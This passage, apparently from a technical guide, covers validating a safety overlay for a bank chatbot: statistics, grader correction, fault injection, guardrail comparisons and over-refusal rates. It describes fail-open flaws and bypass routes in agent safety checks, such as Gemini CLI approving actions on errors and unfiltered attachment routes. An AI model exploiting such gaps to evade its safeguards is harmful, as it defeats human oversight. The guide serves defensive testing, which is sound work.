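The validator can also test the overlay on conversations already known to be harmful. If the overlay catches all of them in a set of 300, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/300, or 1%, on its miss rate. This test provides much more information about the overlay's sensitivity than the 3,000 random conversations, because almost none of those are harmful.

If the overlay misses a few planted cases, the validator needs an ordinary confidence interval, but the textbook formula for one is unreliable for small samples and high percentages. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, Anglin (2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 88% of 30 cases. The textbook interval runs from 76% to 99.6%, while the Wilson interval, which is more accurate here, runs from 72% to 95.5%.

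The 1% bound holds only for cases like the 300. If the validator wrote them all in fluent English and real users ask in other languages, the real miss rate could be anything. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, using a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The prompts scored 0.19 against each other but only about 0.055 against the real queries. Most real users are not attackers, so the gap doesn't prove that the prompts are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

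Planted cases can also test the human reviewers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw in that period had cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The settings differed in other ways too, but laboratory studies also find that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In one simulated baggage check, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing targets fell from 50% to 1%.

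The same effect may well occur in people who read thousands of harmless chats. If reviewers overlook 30% of harmful conversations, their 3,000 readings are equivalent to only 2,100 error-free ones, and the bound rises from 995 misses to about 1,420. Planting harmful cases among the chats measures how often reviewers miss them but may not reduce the misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases improved sensitivity no more than having two people read everything.

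Planting and weighted sampling work best together, because planted cases give a miss rate for each kind of harm and the sample shows roughly how common each kind is. Suppose the overlay misses 2% of planted requests for scam messages and 20% of planted requests for coaching on how to manipulate a particular person. Overall sensitivity is about 94% if scam messages make up 80% of the harm in real traffic and coaching the rest, but about 84% if scam messages make up only 20%. If the sample contains harmful conversations that fit neither kind, the validator can then plant cases like them.

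### Correcting an imperfect grader

Reading at this scale is expensive, so evaluators often give the work to a grader, a language model that labels each conversation according to the policy. Dobi and colleagues report that their graders cut the cost of labelling more than tenfold. But a grader has its own sensitivity and its own specificity, the share of harmless replies that it labels harmless. The rate of harm it reports follows the same formula as an overlay's flag rate, with 1 − specificity as the false positive rate:

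observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula comes from epidemiology (Rogan and Gladen, 1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test data and the human labels used to measure the grader's errors.

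*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on the safety of audio models, provides real numbers for the correction. Humans and a model grader labelled the same 500 replies. The grader labelled unsafe 183 of the 186 replies that the humans considered unsafe, a sensitivity of 98.4%, and labelled safe 271 of the 314 that they considered safe, a specificity of 86.3%. If this grader labels 30% of a new batch unsafe, the corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.863 − 1) / (0.984 + 0.863 − 1), or about 19%, so more than a third of the apparent harm is grader error.

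All 43 of its false alarms were refusals that went on to explain the danger or suggest something legitimate. Other graders undercount harm. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a grader agreed with humans on 93% of 200 replies, but it labelled 100 of them unsafe, while the humans labelled 112. A validator therefore can't tell from an accuracy figure alone whether a grader overcounts or undercounts harm.

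The human labels used for the correction limit how accurate it can be. Lee and colleagues calculate that, even with unlimited test data, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that reports a rate of 30% needs about 200 labelled examples to get the interval under 10 percentage points wide.

The formula fails much sooner when harm is rare. Suppose a far better grader, with a specificity of 99.9%, reads all 994,905 unflagged conversations to find the five misses. It raises about 995 false alarms, which the formula is supposed to subtract. But if the validator measured that specificity on 1,000 harmless conversations and saw one error, the 95% interval for the number of false alarms runs from about 25 to 5,500. The corrected rate could easily be negative, and it would be too imprecise to estimate five misses. A better option is to have humans read the roughly 1,000 conversations the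 grader picked out, since any miss they confirm is real. They still won't see the harmful conversations that both the overlay and the grader missed, which could be a lot if the two are similar models.

The formula also becomes unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because small errors in the inputs then produce large errors in the result. At exactly 1, the grader does no better than chance and the formula divides by zero. Measuring the grader's error rates on one system and reusing them for another is also risky.

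Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows both problems in one example. Two language models answered biology questions, and the first was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The grader's sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.09 on the first model's answers and 1.38 on the second's. Applying the same correction to both models made the first appear 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The uncorrected comparison also made the first model appear less accurate, but by a smaller margin.

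This matters when comparing results with the overlay on and off, because the overlay adds many refusals and fixed messages, and the grader in *SARSteer* had trouble with refusals. The validator should therefore have humans label a random sample of replies from each condition and measure the grader's errors separately for each. Even then, one pair of error rates may not apply to every kind of harm, because graders disagree with one another more on some kinds of harm than on others, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports.

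### When human reviewers disagree

Experts often disagree about the correct label on sensitive subjects, although we have so far treated the human label as the truth. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies about mental health for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies using the same instructions. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is full agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

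Each psychiatrist had a coherent view of good care and applied it consistently, so these disagreements weren't careless errors. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found similar disputes between clinicians, most commonly between one rating of "best practice" and another of "high potential for harm". A majority vote removes careless errors, but it can't settle this kind of dispute because it only shows which view had more supporters on the panel.

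When harm is rare, a small difference in how strictly reviewers apply the policy can greatly change the measured sensitivity. A second reviewer might agree about the 100 harmful conversations in the million but also call 1 in 1,000 of the others harmful, for a total of about 1,100. If the overlay flags the extra thousand no more often than other harmless traffic, it catches 100 of the 1,100, and its sensitivity falls from 95% to 9% even though the overlay hasn't changed. In practice, the overlay probably scores borderline conversations higher than other harmless traffic, so the fall would be smaller. The validator should report the result under each reading of the policy, and the deployer should decide which reading it meant, preferably before the test.

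### Many conversations from one user

The rule of three assumes that conversations are independent, but conversations from the same person are not, because people return to the same subjects and use the same phrases. If one person sent 60 of the 100 harmful conversations, a sensitivity of 95% mostly reflects how well the safety layer detects harm in that person's conversations.

The design effect measures how much information this costs. If each user contributes *m* conversations and ρ is the correlation between the results for one user's conversations, then

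design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

and dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Take 3,000 conversations from 300 users, ten from each. With a correlation of 0.1 the design effect is 1.9, and the sample is worth about 1,580 independent conversations. With a correlation of 0.5 it is worth about 545. If each user's ten conversations always gave the same result, it would be worth 300, and the bound on misses would rise from 995 to nearly 10,000.

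Real chat logs are heavily clustered by user. *RAW* (2026), a study of how users react when a chatbot refuses them, analysed one set of 36,410 conversations, 93% of which came from people who appeared more than once. In another of its sets, grouping conversations by user increased the standard error 6.55-fold, which is equivalent to losing about 98% of the sample.

Planted cases have the same weakness if their writer worked from templates. Suppose the 300 cases are 25 variations on each of 12 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 within each template. The design effect is 3.4, the effective sample size is 88, and the bound on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats using the effective sample size in place of the actual one as a rough guide, and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final figure. Even that may not help when there are very few clusters, because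 the usual corrections then understate the uncertainty, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) explains.

Asking one grader repeatedly adds little for the same reason. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

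The validator can avoid much of the problem by sampling users first and then reading one conversation from each. If the logs have no user identifiers, grouping near-identical messages is a partial substitute. Pilots that compare two groups of users need the same adjustment, as do counts of outside testers' attacks, because one tester's attempts are far from independent.

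## Production readiness: speed, failure behaviour and rollback

All of these error rates apply only to exchanges that the overlay processed. If a server was down, or a request came through a channel that wasn't connected to the overlay, the exchange got no protection.

Before a pilot, the validator therefore has to examine the overlay as running software. The usual model is the production readiness review, which Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes as a process for identifying what a service needs to be reliable. One to three site reliability engineers (SREs), who specialise in keeping large online services running, study the service, work through a checklist and agree on repairs with the developers before the SRE team takes responsibility for it. The checklist covers, for example, whether an update affects an unreasonably large part of the system at once.

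*A State-of-the-practice Release-readiness Checklist for Generative AI-based Software Products* (Patel, Boucher and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar list, compiled from 65 blog posts, talks and other informal sources. The list shows which problems companies discuss, and these may differ from the problems they have. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, which covers financial firms, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) count technical readiness as part of validation and want the evidence to support approval, conditional approval or rejection. On each point the validator should ask for a measurement, a log or a recorded drill, because a "yes" on a form only shows what the team believes.

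### Delay, cost and load

The added delay is the response time with the overlay on minus the response time with it off. Slow requests can't be seen from an average. One filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) took a median of 41 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% of requests took 326 milliseconds or more. If slow requests occur independently, a user who sends ten messages has about a 10% chance of at least one such delay (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The validator should time about 10,000 requests, because in a test of 100 the slowest 1% is a single request.

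When a reply streams, users notice the wait for the first word more than the total time. The streaming check in *ADTGuard* (2026) added about 12% to the total time. It raised the wait for the first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds after a long prompt, and from 25 to 46 milliseconds after a short one. Limits on delay should be in milliseconds rather than percentages, because the wait after a short prompt nearly doubled but few people would notice the difference.

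How much computation the overlay adds depends mostly on whether it needs its own model. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), separate classifiers took 50–90 milliseconds per check on one graphics card, while a probe that reused the base model's computation added about 4 milliseconds. A bank that rents a closed model usually can't access that computation, so it has to pay for a separate classifier. The validator should ask for the cost per thousand exchanges, including retries and checks on tool calls (requests the model sends to other software, such as a payment system).

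Peak load needs a separate test. The invented bank averages about 280 chats an hour (200,000 a month), but thousands of customers might write within minutes if card payments stopped working. The validator can send artificial traffic at twice the busiest rate on record and measure the delay and the share of exchanges that get no decision from the overlay. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that serve language models, includes retry rules that make a small failure worse. If the software retries each failed check three times, an overloaded classifier receives up to four times its normal traffic.

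### Streamed replies and unprotected routes

An overlay can check a streamed reply as a whole, sentence by sentence, or token by token. *SentGuard* (2026) argues for checking each sentence, because a check on the whole reply comes after the user has read it, and single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions.

Even a check that runs often can finish after the text has reached the user. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the time a check takes by the time the base model needs for one token. If this ratio is below 1, the decision arrives before the next token reaches the user. If the model writes a token every 20 milliseconds, a check that takes 41 milliseconds lets about two more tokens out, while one that takes 326 milliseconds lets out about 16, or most of a sentence. Slow checks therefore weaken protection as well as annoying users. The deployer can hold text back until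 the overlay clears it, but replies will be slower.

The validator also needs a list of every route to the model, including the website, the phone app, voice, file uploads, tool calls and any internal tool that shares the same account. Safety checks often miss some of these routes. Microsoft states that the content filter for its Azure models does not cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 open-source AI agents and found that 28 had checks that held only on the main path. In one, an earlier repair had secured only two of the three places where the program displayed replies.

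The validator can look for routes that bypass the overlay by comparing the number of model calls on the provider's bill with the number of decisions in the overlay's log. Matching numbers don't show that the overlay read everything, so the validator should also test each route with a message that the overlay normally blocks, sent as text, inside an attachment, in a tool result, and both early and late in a long conversation. The long conversation matters because an overlay may be able to read less text at once than the base model.

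### Failing open or closed

When an overlay stops working, the system can let traffic through unchecked (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Microsoft's filter fails open. If it is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and returns the usual success code. The only sign is an error message inside the response, so a deployer whose software doesn't check for that message won't know that filtering was skipped.

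For the bank, an hour of failing closed would leave about 280 customers without an answer. If one harmless chat in a thousand comes from a customer reporting a scam, failing closed would turn away one such customer every three or four hours. With a prevalence of 0.05% and a sensitivity of 90%, failing open would let through an average of 0.13 harmful exchanges an hour that the overlay would have caught, or one every eight hours.

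Failing open is better on those averages, but they apply only if fraudsters behave as usual. Someone who notices an outage, or can cause one, may send many requests while it lasts. An overlay meant to prevent help with biological weapons should fail closed, because a single miss could do more harm than any number of unanswered questions.

A deployer can make different choices for different traffic. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes failing closed for high-risk actions and open for lower-risk ones, with mandatory logging. If failures persist, a "circuit breaker" puts the whole system into a reduced mode. In that mode, the bank could answer questions about opening hours from fixed text and give customers with other questions a phone number. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, now tries the last working configuration before failing open or closed, which is better than either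 when a bad update caused the failure.

Sometimes nobody has decided whether a failed check should let requests through or block them. In June 2025 Google Cloud suffered a large outage when Service Control, a program that checks incoming requests against policies and quotas, read a policy with blank fields and crashed. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the faulty code had no switch for enabling it gradually, and such a switch would have exposed the problem in staging. In its incident report, which Ventrata has reposted, Google promises to isolate the checks and make them fail open.

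### A fault-injection test

Written assurances about failure behaviour are weak evidence. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safety check in which a model judges whether an action complies with a policy. Weng and colleagues found that the code approved the action if the model's answer was empty or unreadable, or if the request failed. Two later safeguards would have blocked the action after an error, but the check had already turned every error into an approval. Weng and colleagues found 146 cases of such fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 systems they studied, and judged 23 of the cases technically exploitable.

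Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to observe their effects. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) recommends it for faults that are too rare or unsafe to wait for in live use. For an overlay, the test could go as follows, on a copy of the production system:

1. Choose a harmless message, and another that the overlay blocks but the base model would answer. If the base model would refuse it anyway, its refusal could look like a working overlay.
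2. Send both with everything working, to confirm that the user gets an answer to the harmless message and the fallback for the other.
3. Break one component. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) uses false errors, delays, silently dropped messages and altered data. For the overlay, also try an unreadable rules file and a classifier that gives every exchange the same score.
4. Send both messages again. If the user gets two answers, the system failed open. If the user gets two fallbacks, it failed closed. If only the harmless message gets an answer, a backup check is working.
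5. Repair the component, and record when the alert arrived and how long recovery took.

The validator should judge the safety layer by what reaches the user. In the web-browsing agent Skyvern, Weng and colleagues found that the policy check correctly denied a click, but the code that performed clicks never read the decision.

The test with identical scores is worth running because a broken classifier may produce no error. On 18 November 2025, a data file for Cloudflare's bot detector, a machine-learning model that scores web traffic, doubled in size. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its newer traffic software crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older software kept running but gave all traffic a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked people. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, reports that the outage affected OpenAI and Anthropic, among many others.

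### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's security product Falcon runs partly in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, an update to Falcon's detection rules crashed millions of devices (The Hacker News, 2024).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a type of rule the company added in February, which had 21 input fields, and the program on customers' computers, which supplied only 20 values. The tests and the first live rules all accepted any value in the last field, so the program never tried to read it. One of the July rules required a particular value there. CrowdStrike's automatic validator passed that rule because it was built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. The program then read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. Ten days after the crash, about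 99% of the Windows installations were back online.

CrowdStrike classed these rules as configuration data, not code, and sent them out without a staged rollout. It now sends each new rule to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each, and withdraws the rule if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to accept updates.

A safety overlay has the same weakness, since its blocklists, thresholds and classifier files are also data that the deployer can change in minutes. That speed is a major reason to use an overlay, and releasing changes in stages reduces it. An urgent rule against a new attack might reasonably spend ten minutes at each stage instead of a day, but it should still go through every stage. The bank should ask its supplier for the same control over updates that CrowdStrike's customers now have.

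Staging won't catch everything. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends releasing a change to 5–10% of traffic for 24–48 hours. At the bank, 5% of traffic for two days is about 670 chats. If an update raised the false positive rate from 0.3% to 3%, the bank would see about 20 wrongly blocked chats instead of 2. But it would expect only 0.3 harmful exchanges, so it would learn almost nothing about sensitivity. To detect a loss of sensitivity, the bank has to rerun the labelled test before each update goes live.

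### Versions, logs and rollback

The deployer needs to know which version worked in order to return to it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends pinning the model (requesting a fixed version by name), logging that name with every decision, and replaying recorded cases after each update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds thresholds for each category of risk and a review whenever an update misses one. Pinning isn't a complete defence, because model behaviour can change unannounced. *FailureAtlas* includes such changes, such as when a provider sends requests to a smaller variant at busy times. A short daily test with fixed prompts may reveal them.

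For auditing, Payzun and colleagues propose logging versions, response times, errors, fallbacks and tool calls, while avoiding unnecessary risks to privacy. The bank could record these details, the scores and a coded user number for every exchange, but keep the text of only flagged exchanges and a random sample of the others, which is needed to look for exchanges that the safety layer should have flagged. The bank could delete the text after 90 days unless an appeal is open.

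Alerts should cover errors, delays and exchanges without a decision. To detect an overlay that has stopped flagging, it is better to send a known test message every minute, and raise an alarm if the overlay lets it through, than to wait for a sudden lack of flags. Waiting would be slow at the bank because, at its limit of 0.3% false positives, the overlay would flag about 690 chats a month, or roughly one an hour. Even a working overlay would go a full hour without a flag 38% of the time.

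A rollback rehearsal should start with the alert. In Cloudflare's November outage, an automated test detected trouble within three minutes, but the team took two more hours to focus on restoring the old file. The engineers had first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. If the team already knew the cause, a drill would miss most of that delay. Because an outage could lock its engineers out of their own tools, Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026.

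### Staff and appeals

*AURA* (2026), which describes AI agents that propose changes to recommendation software, requires a named person to own every change that ships. An overlay needs such a person on every shift, with authority to act immediately, without calling a meeting. That person needs one switch that turns off the overlay and another that turns off the whole assistant. Turning off only the overlay helps if it is blocking all users, but the system then fails open, meaning the assistant keeps running without the overlay's protection.

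At six minutes each, 690 flags would take reviewers 69 hours a month, about half of a full-time job. If a bad update raised the false positive rate to 3%, reviewers would have about 6,100 flags a month, or 610 hours of work. The bank should decide in advance which flags reviewers would read first and when it would roll back the update instead.

The fallback message should tell users that an automated check stopped the reply and let them ask for a person to review it. The message also needs to include the fraud line's number, because a customer in the middle of a scam can't wait two days for an appeal.

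### A readiness sheet for the bank

The results in the sheet below are invented. A failure blocks the pilot if it leaves users unprotected without anyone knowing, prevents staff from stopping the system, or causes harm that the bank can't undo. The bank can fix other failures during the pilot if it keeps the pilot small enough to limit the harm.

| Point | Requirement | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
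| Median added delay | At most 150 ms | 70 ms | Met |
| Added delay, slowest 1% | At most 500 ms | 900 ms, with text held back until checked | Fix during pilot |
| Computing cost | At most £2 per 1,000 exchanges | £2.60 | Fix during pilot |
| Load at twice the recorded peak | Every exchange gets a decision | Every exchange did | Met |
| Routes | Model calls match overlay decisions | 300 of 10,000 calls, all with attachments, had no decision | **Blocks pilot** |
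| Classifier stopped | Fixed answers on opening hours, phone number for the rest | As required | Met |
| Classifier returns an empty answer | Same as when stopped | All messages passed unchecked | **Blocks pilot** |
| Versions | Pinned and logged with each decision | As required | Met |
| Personal data in logs | Text of flags and a random sample, for 90 days | Text of every chat, for two years | **Blocks pilot** |
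| Alert when a test message gets through | Within 5 minutes | 4 minutes | Met |
| Authority to switch off | Named person on every shift | Nobody at weekends | **Blocks pilot** |
| Rehearsed rollback | Within 15 minutes of the alert | 25 minutes | Fix during pilot |
| Review of flags | Within one working day | Three days at full traffic | Fix during pilot |
| Appeals | Review link and fraud line in the fallback message | Review link only | **Blocks pilot** |

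The bank could remove the weekend block by running the pilot only on weekdays. It may not need extra staff at first for the slow review of flags, because a pilot with a tenth of the customers would produce only about 70 flags a month. The bank has to repair the other four blocking faults, and the validator has to repeat the tests that exposed them.

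## Tests on labelled conversations

Once the overlay runs reliably, the validator can test it on conversations that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. This measures sensitivity and false positives directly, but the result depends heavily on which conversations the validator picks, so most of the work goes into building the test set. Public sets are a poor choice for the main test because the overlay's developers may have trained it on them.

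### Building a private test set

A set for the bank's chatbot might look like this. The sizes are invented, and the last column applies the bank's acceptance thresholds.

| Part of the set | Size | Source | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 500 | Confirmed fraud cases, and new ones from the validator | At least 464 caught |
| Harmless look-alikes | 500 | Customers reporting scams | At most 10 flagged |
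| Ordinary harmless exchanges | 5,000 | Random sample of the bank's logs | At most 15 flagged |
| Long conversations | 200 | Harmful and harmless, matched for length | No threshold, reported separately |

The overlay has to catch at least 464 of the 500 harmful exchanges, or 92.8%, because the bank wants the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 90%. Without the look-alikes, an overlay could score well by reacting to words such as "password". But the look-alikes are deliberately difficult, so the false positive rate on them is much higher than most customers would experience, and the test includes ordinary exchanges for that reason.

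Harmful exchanges are hard to collect because, under the bank's definition, the reply itself has to be useful to a fraudster, and the base model refuses most such requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 guardrails, got its harmful replies from a model without the usual safety training. However, the choice of model can skew the scores. In the first run, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97% as a guardrail, far ahead of the others, apparently because it recognised the writing style of the synthetic test cases, which another Mistral model had generated. After an unrelated model paraphrased the 380 synthetic requests, the Mistral guardrail's score fell to 94%, while no other guardrail's score changed much. Mixing sources also helps. For most kinds of harm, 30% of the requests in *BELLS-O* were handwritten, 40% came from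 existing datasets and 30% were synthetic, and two of the researchers approved each one.

### Long conversations and other languages

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of how chatbots respond to suicidal users and found that nearly all used single messages written by researchers. Chatbots did worse when the risk was indirect or emerged over several messages, which is how teenagers often talk about suicide.

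The harmful and harmless conversations should be about equally long, or a classifier can succeed by counting messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) left one public collection out of its main comparison because of a confound of this kind. It compared guardrails on human-written conversations by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one. A small version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 reached 0.695 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard reached 0.997, while guessing would give 0.5.

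The validator also has to decide when a flag comes too late. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a safety layer that their company, Sword Health, had built for conversations about self-harm and violence. It caught 92% of the risky conversations but only 57% of the risky messages. Of 264 risky conversations, it raised its first flag at the same message as the psychologists in 146, earlier in 5, one message late in 37 and at least two late in 55. It missed the other 21. If a flag two or more messages late counts as a miss, sensitivity falls from 92% to 71%. Some of the delay reflects uncertainty about where the risk began, since the psychologists themselves often disagreed about it. The bank has a clearer cutoff, because a flag is useless once the customer has received the fraudulent script.

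If the bank adds a second language, translating the English cases will be cheap but unreliable. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in 10 languages and found that 22 were easier to misuse in English than in languages with little training text, contrary to the usual expectation. Severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme results, so native speakers should check every case and also supply harmless ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut in which a non-Latin script alone raises a classifier's harm score. A classifier with this flaw would score well on a test set whose Arabic cases were all harmful.

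### Who labels, and what to do with borderline cases

The labellers should know the subject, have no stake in the result and not see the overlay's decisions. For the bank, two outside fraud specialists could label each exchange separately and a third could settle disputes. The rule for combining their labels can change the result a lot. Five psychologists labelled the conversations for Areias and colleagues, who counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist did. By that rule, 84% of the layer's flags for threats to other people were correct, compared with 55% by majority vote.

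High agreement between labellers can be misleading. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, report perfect agreement between two kidney specialists, but they note that both had received the intended answers beforehand. The agreement shows that the specialists applied the scoring rules consistently, but not whether the answers were right.

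The same study shows why borderline cases need their own score. Yeh and colleagues asked four language models which drugs were missing from the treatment of 100 invented kidney patients. In 20 cases, the medical guideline neither recommends nor discourages one of the drugs for patients so ill, so the researchers made up their own rule. The models followed that rule in 85%, 55%, 10% and 10% of these cases. Without these 20 cases, every model found at least 96.5% of the missing drugs. When the models departed from the rule, they gave explicit reasons, so they had different policies and had not overlooked the drug.

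*BELLS-O* leaves out borderline requests, which makes the labels more reliable and the test easier. The bank would do better to include them, since someone will ask the chatbot to explain a scam for a novel or a school project. The validator can report how often the overlay acts on such requests without counting either outcome as an error, and the bank can decide whether that rate is acceptable.

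### Checking for leakage

Leakage means that test cases, or close copies of them, were in the overlay's training data. The validator can ask the supplier for a list of training sources and search them for long runs of words shared with the test cases and for texts with nearly the same meaning. Suppliers often won't hand over the data, in which case the best protection is to write new cases after the tested version is finished and keep them secret.

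An overlay can have an unfair advantage even if no test case has leaked. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless texts. On unseen texts from the same datasets, one classifier had an AUROC of 0.997. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the classifier on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four base models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. Many of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier could label their texts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time.

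The bank's set could have the same flaw if the fraud department wrote the harmful cases in tidy prose and customers typed the harmless ones on their phones. A simple check is whether a crude program can separate the two groups using only length, spelling and punctuation. If it can, the validator should have the same people rewrite both groups.

### What comparisons of guardrails have found

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Every guardrail was less accurate on the new prompts. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard, the best on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

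Those figures are hard to compare because accuracy counts harmful and harmless prompts together. Going by Young's totals, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were, so a guardrail that lets nearly everything through would lose accuracy without getting any worse at detecting harmful prompts. This seems to have happened to the larger Llama Guard 3. Its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but its sensitivity works out at about 22% on the public prompts and between 19% and 27% on the new ones. Qwen3Guard did get worse, as its sensitivity fell from about 90% to roughly a third.

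Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the training data but says this is unproven. The new prompts were also harder, since they put harmful requests into plausible professional settings. *BELLS-O* suggests that difficulty is a large part of the explanation. On its set of clear-cut requests, many of them newly written, Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. However, Waibl and colleagues used a strict setting that counts "controversial" requests as harmful.

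Results for Google's ShieldGemma are even less consistent. In *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guardrails, the ShieldGemma models flagged harmless material much more often than they missed harmful material. Young found nearly the opposite for the larger ShieldGemma, which passed 95.9% of harmless prompts but caught only 32.2% of harmful ones. Either comparison alone could mislead a deployer choosing a guardrail.

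Over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, varies just as widely. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guardrails on harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. IBM's Granite guardrail flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while ShieldGemma flagged none. Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into the forms that attackers use. Specialised attack detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of them, and general-purpose language models acting as guardrails flagged 14.2%. Lakera Guard caught more attacks than any other detector (95.3%) but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests.

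The 50.4% is a poor guide to live false positives, because few ordinary customers phrase harmless questions like attacks and some deployers would be happy to block such questions anyway. But it suggests that many detectors respond more to a message's form than to its intent. That would be a serious fault at the bank, where scam victims often paste the fraudster's message into the chat.

A guardrail can do well in such comparisons and still fall far short of what a deployer needs. *TRACE* counts PolyGuard-8B among the more balanced guardrails because it missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.11% of harmless ones. If those rates held for the bank's 200,000 monthly chats, PolyGuard-8B would catch about 90 harmful exchanges a month and interrupt about 18,000 harmless ones.

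### Testing the overlay alone and in the whole system

The validator should run the set in two ways. Feeding fixed exchanges to the overlay alone shows which component misses what and makes versions easy to compare. Sending only the users' messages to the complete system shows what customers would receive. However, the base model writes new replies each time, so people or a checked grader must label the output of each run.

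A system can perform poorly even when its components work well. *SAFESHIELD* includes an output check that compares each reply with documents retrieved earlier. When the researchers kept every component but stopped passing those documents to the output check, the accuracy of decisions to release or block a reply fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. Testing the components separately would have missed this drop.

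Wu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how the base model affects the result. Their clinical overlay checks each answer against 15 fixed rules, such as a ban on giving patients a diagnosis. The base model must also fill in a short form stating what kind of advice it is giving. If an answer breaks a rule, the overlay usually sends it back to the model for repair, at most twice, and withholds it if that fails. The researchers ran five base models on 200 synthetic scenarios and 200 based on hospital records. They tested with and without a handoff, which replaced each withheld answer with a message to consult a provider. Without the handoff, they scored the original answer as if the patient had received it.

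The table shows the synthetic scenarios, with the version of the overlay that the researchers recommend.

| Base model | Broke rules, no overlay | Broke rules, handoff on | Answers delivered, handoff on | Broke rules, handoff off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 6.5% | 1.0% | 99.5% | 1.0% |
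| Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 98.5% | 0.5% |

With the handoff on, the five models look almost equally safe, but the overlay has to withhold nearly half of Qwen's answers to achieve this. In a clinic with 1,000 questions a day, staff would have to handle about 15 withheld answers if the base model were Sonnet and 485 if it were Qwen. The difference comes mainly from how well each model repairs its mistakes. With a simpler version of the repair request, Sonnet succeeded in 21 of 22 attempts and Qwen in 5 of 103. Qwen often failed because it could not fill in the form correctly.

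With the handoff on, the low rates cover only the overlay's rules, but those rules were the same for all five models, so the comparison between models still holds. With 200 scenarios per model, each rate is uncertain by several percentage points, which is too little to explain a gap between 0.5% and 49.5%.

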